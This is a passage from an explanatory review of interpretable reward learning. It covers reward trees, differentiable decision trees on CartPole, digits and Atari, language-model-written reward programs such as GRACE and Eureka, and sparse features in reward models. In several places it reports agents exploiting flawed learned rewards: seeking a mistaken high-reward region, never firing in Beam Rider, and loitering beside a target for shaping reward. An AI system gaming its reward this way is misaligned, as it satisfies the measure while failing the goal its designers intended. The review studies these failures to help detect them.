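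One leaf is clearly a mistake. It gives a high reward for being more than 73 away from the other jet, and the only evidence for it is a single step from flight 77, the eighth best of the 200. Each flight took part in about ten comparisons on average, so raising one flight's score can correct several predictions, which may be why pruning did not remove the leaf. The leaf is a small version of the remote spot in the Mirage reward, in that it hardly affects the average error but a policy could learn to seek it out.

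Over all the steps in the 200 flights used to grow the tree, its rewards had a correlation of 0.903 with the true rewards, so they account for about 82% of the variation. Bewley and colleagues could not have found the missing distance or the mistaken leaf from the correlation alone. They found both by reading the tree and comparing it with the true reward. With human raters, there would be no formula for the true reward, and a reader would have to judge from experience whether 43.3 was a sensible threshold.

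### Does the gap close as the true reward gets less linear?

The network's median regret ratio differs from the better tree's by 0.120 on Follow, 0.070 on Chase and 0.036 on Land. The true reward for Follow is linear, while those for Chase and Land have progressively more terms and sudden jumps. Bewley and colleagues suggest that trees come closer to matching networks as the true reward becomes more complex and less linear, but say that testing this would take further experiments.

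A plausible reason for such a trend is that a tree can represent a jump with one split but has to approximate a slope with a series of steps. If each of Follow's three features has just three levels, covering every combination takes 27 leaves, more than these trees usually had.

Land doesn't fit this explanation well. Its reward has four jumps, but 11 of its 13 features also have slopes, and a tree would need 2,048 leaves to cover every combination of just two levels for each of those 11. The trees did well on Land with about 20 leaves, so a rough version of the reward was probably enough to land the jet. The ratio also depends on how badly random control does, and if it does terribly on one task, every learned reward looks good there. The three tasks differ in too many ways to show that nonlinearity narrows the gap.

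Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023) report the same experiments for an aerospace audience in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*. In the results section they repeat the call for further experiments, but in the conclusion they present the narrowing gap as a finding.

### Trials with human raters

People have supplied the preferences for reward trees only in tasks simpler than aircraft handling. In an online survey by Bewley and Lecue, 62 people each compared ten pairs of videos for each of four tasks, giving 620 preferences per task. The trees used between 4 and 11 state and action variables.

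Agents trained on the resulting trees did almost as well as those trained on synthetic preferences in two of the tasks, balancing a pendulum and landing a spacecraft, but failed in the other two. In a small maze with food in the top right corner, the tree gave a high reward to the whole upper third, so the agent had no reason to go on to the food. Most of the recorded trajectories that reached the upper third had continued to the food, and because the method credited every step equally, it could not distinguish the part that mattered.

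In the fourth task, a car had to drive around obstacles to a goal. The trained car sometimes made no attempt to reach it, and the tree's rules showed why. One rule penalised leaving a narrow corridor straight ahead of the starting position. The car always started facing right, so it reached goals on that side more easily, and most successful runs had stayed in the corridor. Other rules rewarded facing away from a distant goal. Successful cars had often turned away to get around an obstacle, while many unsuccessful ones had driven straight at the goal and got stuck. The researchers already knew from the car's behaviour that something was wrong, but reading the tree helped them see what to fix, such as the balance of starting positions.

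One of the researchers also acted as the rater while an agent was learning. In the first spacecraft run, the reward stopped changing after 100 episodes. The tree rewarded being near the ground at any speed, and the agent crashed. In a second run, the rater gave the same number of preferences, spread over 190 episodes. The new tree penalised descending faster than a threshold of 0.55, and the agent landed softly. The rater could correct the fault only because they were still giving preferences when it appeared.

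None of the trees grown from human preferences split on the agent's actions. People seem to have judged what happened rather than which controls the agent used. However, the final tree was sometimes quite sensitive to the size penalty, so the rules a person reads depend partly on a setting the researchers chose.

The 2023 paper proposes using reward trees to score pilots and explain the scores to trainees. It also suggests growing a separate tree for each expert to show where experts disagree. The preferences it used still came from oracles, and it calls for studies with real experts. Bewley's January 2024 doctoral thesis, *Tree Models for Interpretable Agents*, still lists thorough user evaluations in real-world settings as future work.

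Asking human raters about individual features might help prevent mistakes like the closing-speed rule. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024), people chose between mushrooms and also described their preferences about individual features. The reward models learned from their answers were not trees, but they beat the baselines, especially when the true reward was sparser. A pilot who said that closing speed didn't matter would give the learner information missing from a choice between two whole flights.

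## Decision trees that score images, from CartPole to Atari

The reward tree for the fast jet could test distance and altitude because its designers had defined 30 features by hand. An image has only pixels, and a single pixel means little. In *Interpretable Reward Learning via Differentiable Decision Trees*, a 2022 workshop paper, Kalra and Brown used tests that weigh all the pixels at once. They extended the work in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, presented at the Reinforcement Learning Conference in 2024. The 2024 paper applies one method to inputs of 2, 784 and 28,224 numbers.

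### Soft questions, soft outputs and hard outputs

In a *differentiable decision tree*, a question does not send an input entirely one way. It gives a probability of going left:

p(left) = σ(β(w·x + b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x is the input, w holds one weight for each value in x, b is an offset, and β controls how sharp the decision is. When β is 1, a total of 0 inside the inner brackets sends the input left with a probability of 50%, and a total of 2 raises this to 88%. The probability changes smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can adjust every question and leaf together to fit the Bradley-Terry formula. The designer chooses the tree's depth d in advance, which gives it 2ᵈ − 1 questions and 2ᵈ leaves.

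Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, used trees of this kind to simplify an existing network. On handwritten digits, their network was 99.21% accurate. A tree of depth 8 reached 94.45% when it learned from the correct labels alone, and 96.76% when it also learned from the network's predictions. Kalra and Brown instead fit the tree directly to comparisons, so their rewards are simple by design. They leave distilling existing reward networks to future work.

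The trees were tested with two kinds of leaf. For a *class leaf*, the designer lists the possible rewards, such as 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the leaf learns a probability for each. For an *interpolation leaf*, the designer gives only a minimum and a maximum, and the leaf learns a value in between.

A finished tree can produce a reward in two ways. The *soft output* averages all the leaves, weighted by the probability of reaching each one. The *hard output* uses only the most probable leaf. If that is a class leaf, the output is its most probable reward.

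Suppose the top question sends an image left with a probability of 60%. On the left, the next question divides it evenly between leaves worth 0 and 0.2. On the right, the next question gives 90% to a leaf worth 1 and 10% to a leaf worth 0.5. The soft output is

0.30 × 0 + 0.30 × 0.2 + 0.36 × 1 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.44

The hard output is 1, because 36% is the largest of the four probabilities. A reader can trace it to two answers, whereas the soft output, 0.44, depends on all three questions. At depth 4, the hard output depends on 4 questions and the soft output on 15. Frosst and Hinton found that averaging was slightly more accurate, but they used the most probable leaf because the explanation of an average grows exponentially with depth.

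Training always uses the soft output, because choosing a single leaf gives no gradient to train on. The hard output is therefore a simplification made after training, and the two outputs can differ, as 0.44 and 1 do in the example.

### CartPole: a good policy from a wrong reward

For CartPole, Kalra and Brown used a tree that took the cart's position and the pole's angle as inputs. It had three questions and four class leaves, with possible rewards of 0 and 1. The true reward was the usual one, which requires the cart to stay within 2.4 units of the centre and the pole to stay nearly upright. A program used this reward to label 2,000 pairs of clips from a random policy. Every episode ran for 200 steps, even if the pole fell, because stopping early would have revealed information about the true reward.

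Because the tree had only two inputs, the researchers could draw each question as a coloured map of positions and angles. The maps showed that the tree gave a reward of 1 for small angles and had no boundary near the edges of the track. In the random clips, the pole usually fell long before the cart could leave the track, so the comparisons contained little evidence that position mattered.

They then trained policies from the usual starting positions near the centre and from positions between 2.35 and 2.45, at the edge of the permitted range. The table gives average scores under the true reward, out of 200.

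| Reward used in training | Usual starts | Starts at the track's edge |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, soft output | 190.9 | 8.8 |
| Tree, hard output | 200.0 | 7.7 |
| Neural network | 156.3 | 20.7 |
| True reward | 200.0 | 172.0 |

Kalra and Brown call this *silent misalignment*, meaning that the reward is wrong but the policy trained on it behaves well in the usual environment, so watching the policy would not reveal the fault. The network's lower score from the usual starting states is weak evidence about its reward, because in three of its ten training runs the policy seems to have lost skills it had already learned.

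The tree was also too small to express the true reward. The acceptable positions and angles form a rectangle on the map, but an input passes only two questions before reaching a leaf. Each question splits the map along one straight line, and two lines cannot enclose an area, so any region with a reward of 1 must extend without limit in some direction. The network did not have this limit and failed in the same way, which suggests that the biased data were enough to cause the mistake.

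This is the study's clearest success for readability, but a reader has to know beforehand that position should matter, because nothing in the maps shows that it is missing.

### Handwritten digits

The next tasks were gridworlds in which each square shows a 28 × 28 pixel image of a handwritten digit, and the reward for being in a square is its digit's value. Neither the tree nor the agent receives that value, so the tree has to learn from comparisons between paths that a 3 is worth more than a 2.

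The table shows how much of the best possible return a policy earned when trained on each learned reward, averaged over 100 grids.

| Digits | Leaves | Class leaves, soft | Class leaves, hard | Interpolation leaves, soft | Interpolation leaves, hard | Neural network | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 2 | 92.4% | 82.3% | 100.0% | 100% | 98.2% | 7.4% |
| 0 to 3 | 4 | 71.7% | 71.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% | 99.5% | 7.6% |
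| 0 to 9 | 16 | 79.6% | 79.6% | 97.3% | 92.9% | 97.7% | 7.9% |

Interpolation leaves did much better than class leaves, though they needed less information from the designer. With class leaves and digits from 0 to 3, two of the four leaves learned a reward of 0 and the other two learned 3, so the hard output could never be 1 or 2. Kalra and Brown attribute the better results to interpolation leaves being able to output any value in a range. But the soft output of a class leaf can also take any value between the lowest and highest rewards on its list, so class leaves probably did worse because they were harder to train.

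The tree with four interpolation leaves is easy to read. To explain a question, the researchers started from a blank image, switched each pixel on and off, and plotted how much the routing changed. The top question separated 1s and 2s from 0s and 3s. The lower questions separated 1s from 2s by the vertical stroke of the 1 and the curves of the 2, and 0s from 3s by the left side of the 0 and the middle cusp of the 3. Each question is a weighted sum, so one picture of its 784 weights explains it completely. People can interpret the picture because the digits are all centred and about the same size, so a given pixel plays much the same role in every image.

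To interpret the tree with 16 leaves, Kalra and Brown used example images, arranged in *synthetic traces* from most to least likely to go left. The traces suggest that the first split separates upright strokes from round shapes, but 2s, 3s, 5s and 8s can go either way, depending on the handwriting. A reader can no longer match each leaf to a digit, and they concede that it is hard to say exactly how the tree sorts its inputs.

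With ten digits, the hard output also matched the soft output less closely. On new comparisons between paths through these grids, the soft output was right 90.8% of the time, the hard output 81.8%, and the network 92.4%. The soft and hard outputs must therefore disagree on at least 9% of the pairs. For digits from 0 to 3, their accuracies differed by only 2.4 percentage points.

### Breakout and Beam Rider

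In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. In Beam Rider, the player's ship shoots at approaching enemies. The input is a stack of four screens. A single weight per pixel does not work because the ball can be anywhere, so Kalra and Brown put a *convolutional layer* into each question. It slides small pattern detectors across the screen before the weighted sum. Each question is now a small neural network, though the trees for both games have only three questions and four interpolation leaves.

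The comparisons came from Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. They recorded 12 games played by an agent at different stages of its training, ranked the games by score and hid the score display. Their method, T-REX, fits a network with four convolutional layers to these rankings. Kalra and Brown used T-REX as the baseline.

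Some leaves in the researchers' first trees were unreachable. Both lower questions in the Breakout tree sent every screen left, so the tree was effectively a single question with two possible answers. They trained a second set of trees with a *balance penalty*, borrowed from Frosst and Hinton, which pushes each question to send about half its inputs each way.

The table shows game scores over ten training runs. The interquartile mean averages only the middle half of the results, so a few lucky runs affect it less.

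| Reward used in training | Breakout, mean | Breakout, interquartile mean | Beam Rider, mean | Beam Rider, interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, soft output | 20.2 | 12.8 | 237.2 | 94.9 |
| Tree, hard output | 50.0 | 16.6 | 189.4 | 64.1 |
| Tree with balance penalty, soft output | 83.5 | 29.3 | 39.9 | 30.2 |
| Tree with balance penalty, hard output | 51.5 | 15.0 | 107.6 | 7.6 |
| T-REX network | 58.3 | 48.9 | 323.1 | 254.9 |

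One tree has a higher mean than the network in Breakout, but only because of a few very good runs. The network has a much higher interquartile mean in both games. The balance penalty helped the soft output in Breakout and hurt it in Beam Rider. Forcing an even split is odd when important events, such as hitting a ship, appear in only a small share of the screens.

The best tree in each game used the soft output, which is unreadable. Kalra and Brown suspect that the hard output makes the reward too sparse to learn from. The hard output changes only when a screen crosses from one leaf to another, whereas the soft output rises gradually as the screen nears the boundary. Devidze described this conflict between interpretability and informativeness in reward design.

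The Atari scores support this only weakly. Without the balance penalty, the hard output beat the soft one on both measures in Breakout, and the spread between runs was usually larger than the mean. The ten-digit results are steadier evidence, although the loss there was only 4.4 points of return. Trees used as policies can lose far more. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024), soft trees that scored 500 on CartPole during training scored 128 after conversion to ordinary trees with yes-or-no questions.

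Training the agent on the soft output and showing people the hard one would avoid this drawback, but someone would then have to test how well the two agree.

The baseline also scored far below the results in its original study. Brown and colleagues, who used a different training algorithm, reported 221.3 for T-REX in Breakout and 3,335.7 in Beam Rider. Every Beam Rider score in the table is below 686, the average score of the recorded games that the rewards were learned from. The comparison therefore doesn't show how either kind of reward would perform with stronger training.

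### Faults visible before training

The trees did reveal faults before anyone trained a policy on them. For each question in the Atari trees, Kalra and Brown displayed the screen most likely to go left and the one least likely to. In Breakout, the two screens differed in how many bricks were missing, and the tree gave more reward when more were gone. The true reward is for hitting a brick, and the researchers found no sign that any question detected a hit. A policy that clears bricks quickly does well under both rewards, so this is another silent misalignment. It could matter for a player good enough to clear the whole wall, because a new wall then appears, so the learned reward favours leaving the last brick in place.

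In Beam Rider, one question gave a reward of 1 to screens where a shot was about to hit an enemy, and 0 to screens where it had just done so. A yellow flash appears both when an enemy is destroyed and when the player loses a life, so the tree had apparently treated all such flashes as bad. Policies trained on the trees often moved to one side of the screen, avoided being hit and never fired.

The Breakout fault is a case of causal confusion, like the closing-speed rule in the jet's tree. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) show in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that such confusion can persist even with a large amount of data. They trained reward networks on 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated tasks: reaching for a target, feeding a person and scratching an itch. The networks predicted between 93% and 98% of new comparisons correctly.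 Policies trained on them succeeded 10%, 60% and 1% of the time respectively, compared with 83%, 99% and 97% for policies trained on the true rewards. The learned rewards also scored the less successful policies above the more successful ones, so poor policy training does not explain the failures.

The feeding reward failed because the network learned to reward a lower *signed* distance between spoon and mouth, which keeps falling as the spoon passes the mouth and moves behind the person's head. It learned this because the spoon nearly always approached from the front in the training data. Removing irrelevant inputs helped in the reaching task but not in this one, because the distance is relevant to feeding. For the same reason, a list of the features the reward depends on would not have revealed the problem.

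Kalra and Brown report that the T-REX policies in Beam Rider also avoided firing, and that they could not have diagnosed this from the network before training. The tree's advantage is real but smaller than this suggests, because example images can be used to inspect networks too. Brown and colleagues had already published the screens that their networks scored highest and lowest. In Breakout, the highest-scoring screen had many bricks missing and the lowest had none, which hints at the same fault. In Beam Rider, the highest-scoring screen showed an enemy being destroyed, which looks correct. The tree adds a pair of examples for each question, so a reader can see two steps of the decision separately.

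The reader also has to guess which difference between the example screens matters. Screens with many missing bricks come from later in the game, and the ball and paddle are in different places too. Editing the images, as Michaud and colleagues did when they deleted goal blocks from their maze, would show which difference matters. The tree's three questions and four leaves are as simple as in CartPole, but a person cannot read the questions themselves, and much of the explanation must therefore come from outside the tree.

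### Readable rewards from pixels since then

Later work on image-based rewards has improved accuracy without making the rewards readable in this way. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) fits rewards to the outputs of large pretrained vision networks, and these rewards are precise enough to use on real robots. The result suggests that these networks already contain the information a reward needs, though not in a form a person can inspect.

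Efforts to make learned rewards readable have mostly turned from pixels to named objects. Tien and colleagues had found that the itch-scratching reward improved drastically once its inputs included a ready-made feature for whether a scratch had occurred. *OCALM* (Kaufmann, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) has a language model write an Atari reward as a short program about objects such as cars and chickens. Policies trained on these programs performed nearly as well as those trained on the true score in Freeway and Seaquest, but not in Pong. The researchers could find, by reading the code, a bug that kept one variant's Freeway program from identifying the player's chicken. However, the language model writes the program from a description of the game rather than from human comparisons, and a tool with access to the correct values supplied the objects' positions, so the method did not have to identify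 objects from pixels.

*Code as Reward* (Venuto, Islam and colleagues, 2024) starts from images instead. It uses a vision-language model to write programs that find the relevant objects and check whether the agent has completed each part of a task. An automatic test accepts programs that report success in two expert runs and rarely report it in 100 random ones. The test catches many errors, but a CartPole program that checked only the pole's angle could pass, because experts keep the pole up and random policies soon drop it.

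Named objects do not prevent causal confusion either. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes Pong policies that track the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, which works because the opponent always follows the ball. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) finds that policies with object-based inputs cope better with changes in a game's appearance, but still rely on shortcuts that fail when the rules change. A reward could contain the same mistake, but if it were written in terms of objects, a reader would see "paddle" where "ball" should be, without comparing screens.

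## Rewards written as short programs by language models

In OCALM, a language model writes a reward program for each Atari game from a description of the game. GRACE (Sapora et al., October 2025, revised January 2026) instead infers the program from an expert's behaviour.

### How GRACE finds a program

GRACE starts with recordings of an expert and of a policy acting at random. A language model reads examples and writes a first batch of reward functions that each map a state to a number. If the expert's recordings include irrelevant steps, the model can first pick out the states that complete the task, and GRACE then treats the rest as non-expert states.

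A fitness score borrowed from AIRL measures how well each program separates expert states from the others:

fitness = average of log D over expert states + average of log(1 − D) over other states

D = exp r / (exp r + π)

Here r is the program's reward, and π is the policy's probability of taking the recorded action. D estimates how likely it is that the state came from the expert. If π is always 0.5, a program that gives every state a reward of 0 has a fitness of about −1.5, and one that gives 2 to expert states and −2 to the others has a fitness of about −0.3. The upper limit is 0.

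Gradient descent doesn't work on code, so GRACE uses *evolutionary search*. It picks programs from the current batch, favouring those with high fitness. For each one, it shows the language model the source code, some states that the program scored incorrectly and the rewards it gave them. The model then writes a corrected version. GRACE keeps the best programs and repeats the process for up to 100 rounds.

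The last step trains a new policy on the best program for a limited time and adds its trajectories to the non-expert recordings. If the policy earns reward without doing the task, the next round of search can learn from that example. But the step also labels the trajectories non-expert when the policy does the task properly. Sapora and colleagues used this step only for simulated robots and judged it unnecessary elsewhere.

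### Mazes from eight demonstrations

BabyAI is a set of gridworlds with instructions such as "open the door matching the key". Sapora and colleagues gave GRACE eight expert demonstrations per task and gave GAIL, an adversarial method, 2,000. When GAIL had only eight demonstrations, its success rate was close to zero on most tasks. The table shows how often the trained policies succeeded.

| Task | True reward | GAIL, 2,000 demonstrations | GRACE, 8 demonstrations |
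|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 100% | 35% | 100% |
| Open two doors | 100% | 37% | 100% |
| Open a door in a given location | 39% | 40% | 100% |
| Pick up an object | 10% | 0% | 9% |
| Open the door matching the key | 79% | 20% | 35% |
| Sort two balls into the right rooms | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 20 tasks | 68% | 47% | 71% |

GRACE did at least as well as GAIL on every task. On seven tasks it also beat the true reward, which is given only for success and so provides little for an agent to learn from early in training. Part of GRACE's lead over GAIL may come from its inputs. Its programs read a grid of numbers that encode each square's object and colour, whereas GAIL's reward was a vision-language model that had to work from images.

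The programs also separated expert states from the others perfectly in all 20 tasks, on recordings that the search had not used, but this didn't guarantee the right reward. For the two-door task, GRACE often proposed programs that ignored the order in which the agent opened the doors. For the sorting task, some programs rewarded dropping the balls anywhere. A random policy rarely opens both doors or moves both balls, so the recordings probably contained few examples of doors opened in the wrong order or balls dropped in the wrong place. Sapora and colleagues say that one relevant counterexample easily fixes such errors, but somebody has to notice the error first. A reader who knows that order matters can check whether any line of the program deals with it.

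### Four robots

For the robots, the table gives average returns under the true reward. GRACE needed about 2,000 calls to a language model per robot.

| Robot | Trained on true reward | GRACE with GPT-4o | GRACE with Qwen3-Coder | GAIL, 10 demonstrations | GAIL, 200 | AIRL, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,143 | 2,106 | 1,902 | 2,056 | 2,028 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 2,072 | 2,229 | 790 | 1,982 | 2,108 |
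| Ant | 6,239 | 5,707 | 6,085 | 3,871 | 5,521 | 4,308 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 | 5,921 | 4,772 | 6,521 | 6,512 |

Humanoid is the only robot on which both adversarial methods clearly beat GRACE. Its state has hundreds of numbers, and Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model cannot reason well over such long arrays written as text. To help, they let the model write a debugging function that compares each number's average and spread between expert and non-expert states.

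Their explanation is plausible, but the scores support it only weakly. On Humanoid, GRACE still reached 90% to 92% of the return earned with the true reward. On Walker, a much simpler robot, it reached 77% to 83%, though the Walker scores varied by almost 600 between runs.

The paper's appendix prints a 36-line program for Hopper, which comes down to one formula:

R = 3 max(0, s₅) − max(0, −s₅) − c|s₀| − c|s₁| − (the positive parts of s₂, s₃, s₄, s₆, s₇ and s₁₀)

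where c is 2 for positive values and 2.5 for negative ones. In the simulator's standard list, s₅ is forward speed, so the first term rewards hopping forwards. The formula uses 9 of the 11 state variables, so it has little feature sparsity. It resembles the sparse linear rewards for the same kind of robot, except that the weights change at zero.

A comment in the program misdescribes what the code rewards. It describes a strong bonus for negative values of s₀ and s₁, but the line below it adds 2 × min(0, s₀), which lowers the reward whenever s₀ is negative. A later line subtracts another 0.5 for each unit. A value of −1 therefore lowers the reward by 2.5, a value of +1 lowers it by 2, and 0 is best.

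### Setting a timer on a phone

The largest inputs came from the Android clock app, where the tasks were to set a timer, run a stopwatch and pause one. The reward program reads the *view hierarchy*, a structured text description of the labels and buttons on the screen, including which are selected. It doesn't receive the screenshot, which has millions of pixels. The language model was given both the screenshot and the description when it wrote the program.

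Sapora and colleagues used 28 expert recordings and about 800 recordings from other apps, such as the calculator. A program could separate the expert recordings from the others just by checking which app was open. The optional cleaning step makes this harder, because unfinished clock screens then count as non-expert states, but it leaves the language model to decide which screens show success. The programs classified the held-out data perfectly, but only about six of those recordings came from experts.

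The timer program has about 220 lines, and most of them extract numbers from text. The reward itself is short:

- 0.2 for opening the Timer tab
- up to 0.7 more for typing the right digits in order
- 100 if the digits match the request exactly

To set a six-hour timer, an agent on the Timer tab types 6, 0, 0, 0, 0 and receives rewards of 0.34, 0.48, 0.62, 0.76 and finally 100. The code includes a comment that the timer counts as set even if nobody has started it, so a reader can decide whether that is what the user wanted.

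The text-handling code has faults that the recordings evidently didn't expose. If the request contains no digits, the program defaults to one minute, so it would reward an agent for setting a one-minute timer when asked for "half an hour". It reads "1.5 hours" as five hours, because it takes the whole number just before the word "hours". It also searches for the English label "Timer" and would not find the tab on a phone set to another language. Sapora and colleagues warn that programs can fail completely when such a fixed assumption doesn't hold, whereas neural networks often degrade more gradually.

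Anyone who knows Python can find these faults without training a policy, which would be close to impossible if the reward were a network. But they have to read the tedious parts of the program, because the faults are in the code that reads the request and the screen, not in the three rules.

### Length, shared functions and shaping

Unlike the score used to prune the jet's reward trees, GRACE's fitness score does not penalize length, so a program can contain unneeded code without scoring lower. At least two helper functions in the timer program seem to have no effect on the reward.

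When Sapora and colleagues evolved a single reward for many maze tasks, the programs came to share a library of functions. The language model added many new functions in the first ten rounds and then mostly reused existing ones. Readers only have to check each shared function once, but to understand the reward for one task, they first have to find out which functions it calls. The resulting reward had a success rate of 92%, compared with 95% for the true reward and 31% for GAIL.

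Shaping terms are harder to read correctly than long code. In outline, an evolved program for reaching an object is:

```
agent or target not visible:   reward = 0
target directly in front:      reward = 100
otherwise:                     reward = 1 / (1 + distance)
```

The second line rewards the goal, and the third is meant to help training. The third line isn't potential shaping, because the agent earns it at every step, even when standing still. An agent that stands beside the target but faces away earns 0.5 per step. With episodes of at most 100 steps and γ = 0.999, the discounted total is about 48, less than the 100 for finishing. If episodes lasted more than about 220 steps, standing there would earn more than finishing. The program would be the same, so a reader has to know the episode length to tell which behaviour it favours.

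However, shaping is sometimes necessary. A correct reward for the two-door task left the agent stuck until the researchers asked the language model to add intermediate rewards.

Researchers disagree about whether visible code is enough to make a reward interpretable. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes the reward programs its method produces as white-box code. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (Memery and Subr, 2026) objects that these rewards lack interpretability and compositional structure.

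An example in the Eureka paper supports the objection. The program rewards a robot hand for turning an object to a target orientation and includes a term called an angular velocity penalty. The name suggests that the penalty grows with speed. In fact it is zero up to a speed of 0.5, jumps to its maximum just above that, and then shrinks as speed increases. After weighting, the penalty is about 0.12 at a speed of 0.6 but only 0.001 at 1.5. As with the Hopper comment, the label is misleading, and a reader has to work through the arithmetic to see what the program rewards.

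Memery and Subr build rewards from a library of small programs that each detect a named event in a physics simulation, such as a ball rolling over an obstacle. Their search penalises long programs. A reward made of named events is easier to follow, as long as each detector matches its name. The search score favours detectors that give similar results on similar simulations and add something new to the library, but it doesn't directly measure whether they match their names.

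### Formulas from symbolic regression

Before GRACE, researchers had extracted reward formulas from expert data using *symbolic regression*, which searches for a mathematical expression that fits the data. One method, from *Deep Symbolic Regression*, uses a neural network to write candidate formulas symbol by symbol, such as "3", then "×", then "speed". Training makes the network more likely to write formulas like the few best in each batch. The average candidate can be poor because the user needs only one good formula. To fit a reward, the search can score each formula on how well it separates expert behaviour from other behaviour, much as GRACE does.

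The large network is needed only during the search, which produces a single expression. This expression is usually shorter than a GRACE program, but it cannot easily parse an instruction or look for a label on a screen. A language model also adds knowledge of what doors, keys and timers are for. On Hopper, this knowledge was of little use because the inputs were unnamed numbers, and GRACE's program was close to a formula.

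### Eureka and the missing goal

Eureka gives GPT-4 a written task description and the simulator's source code. GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs, and a policy is trained on each and scored with the true reward. GPT-4 then receives the best program, its score and a record of how each part of the reward changed during training, and writes 16 new versions. Ma and colleagues ran five rounds per search and repeated the search five times, training up to 400 policies per task. The resulting programs trained better policies than expert-written rewards on 83% of 29 robot tasks.

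Eureka uses the true reward for scoring, so a reward program only has to be good to learn from and doesn't have to express the goal. Most of the programs correlated weakly with the human-written rewards, and the correlation tended to be lower on harder tasks. A few correlated negatively and still trained much better policies. The true reward is therefore a better guide than the program to what the robot is supposed to do.

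GRACE has no access to the true reward, so its program is a hypothesis about what the expert was trying to do. This makes the program more useful to read, but it also makes its mistakes matter more. The search can find a program that fits the recordings perfectly but rewards the wrong goal, as in the sorting task. Eureka would give that program a low score if the policy trained on it put the balls in the wrong rooms.

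### Program rewards published in 2026

Most of the 2026 methods start from a stated task, as Eureka does. *EvoNav* (2026), for example, evolves navigation rewards from a short specification and a simple starting reward. Several of the 2026 methods separate the goal from the help given during training, which makes the resulting reward easier to read.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, have GPT-4o split a robot task into stages and write a function Φ that measures progress through them. The reward is

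γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + a bonus for success

The first two terms are potential shaping, so a mistake in Φ can slow learning but cannot change the goal. A reader can find the goal by reading only the bonus. The agent loitering beside its target would gain nothing from this shaping, because its progress doesn't change.

In *Beyond Pixels*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) also use a program as the potential, but their method, FLORA, fits it to five demonstrations. Sapora and colleagues concede that a reward for "navigate to the cat" is hard to program because code has no simple way to recognise a cat from pixels, and suggest letting programs call pretrained vision models. FLORA gets around this by using vision models to track points on the gripper and the relevant objects, and the program reads only how those points move.

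FLORA also directly compares a program with a neural network. Both received the same tracked movements and had the same training objective. On successful runs, the network's output followed progress slightly better than the program's, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.97. The test also included partial successes and random behaviour, where the program's ranking had a correlation of 0.80 with the simulator's, compared with 0.60 for the network's. The restriction to code apparently kept the program from merely learning to recognise the demonstrations, which were few and all successful. When the objects started in new positions, the program's lead narrowed, with correlations of 0.57 for the program and 0.52 for the network.

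The researchers say that FLORA eliminates reward hacking by construction. But this guarantee covers only the shaping, and the reward for success comes from a separate detector that could be wrong. Shaping can also hinder learning. If a peg jams in a hole, the robot has to pull it back before trying again, but FLORA penalises that step even though it is part of the best policy.

*InterEvolve* (Xu, Bian and colleagues, 2026) applied staged reward programs to a humanoid robot. Each stage has its own reward and a condition for moving on, and an existing controller carries out the program without retraining. A separate *verifier* lists the conditions for success. For kicking a box to a mark, these include staying upright and keeping the hands off the box. The language model that revises the program cannot change the verifier, so the goal stays clear even if the program contains an odd strategy,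 such as walking around a box while pulling on it to rotate it.

InterEvolve also rejects any program that reads a feature not on a declared list. The list shows a reader everything the reward could depend on, but it limits what the reward can express. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) notes that writing rewards as code moves much of the difficulty into choosing features and measuring them reliably. For example, if no feature records damage to the box, no program can penalise the robot for crushing it.

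## Sparse features inside reward models for language models

A reward program for a robot reads quantities that somebody has already measured and named, such as speed or the position of a box. Nobody has a comparable list for a chatbot's answers. A reward model works instead from a *hidden state*, a few thousand numbers that the network computes from the prompt and the response. Its last step is simple, as Nadaf points out in *reward-lens* (2026):

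r = w·h + b

Here h is the hidden state at the last token (a word or part of a word), w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. This is the same kind of weighted sum as in the robot tasks, but in a typical model with eight billion parameters it has 4,096 inputs, and none of them has a name. Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to try to find features they can name.

### Turning a hidden state into features

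Single numbers in a hidden state tend to respond to several unrelated things. The *superposition hypothesis* explains this by supposing that a network represents more features than it has numbers. Each feature is a *direction*, meaning a fixed pattern across all the numbers, and any one text contains only a few features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the idea as

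h = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_Md_M

where each d is a direction and each z is the strength of that feature, which is nearly always zero.

A sparse autoencoder tries to learn the directions from examples. Its encoder converts the hidden state into strengths, and its decoder rebuilds the hidden state from them:

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function f sets weak strengths to zero, and the columns of W_dec are the learned directions. Training minimises

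‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second is the L1 penalty. A popular variant called *TopK* drops the L1 penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths.

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, and the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0) for apologies, (0, 1) for code and (0.6, 0.8) for recipes. The state (1.2, 1.6) could be 1.2 units of apology plus 1.6 of code, or 2 units of recipe. Both reconstruct the state exactly, but their L1 totals are 2.8 and 2, so the penalty favours the recipe. If the reward weights are 1 and −0.5, the state's reward is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. Each unit of recipe contributes 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the 2 units of that single feature account for the whole reward.

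In general, for an autoencoder at the last layer,

r = Σ zᵢ(w·dᵢ) + a constant + w·(h − ĥ)

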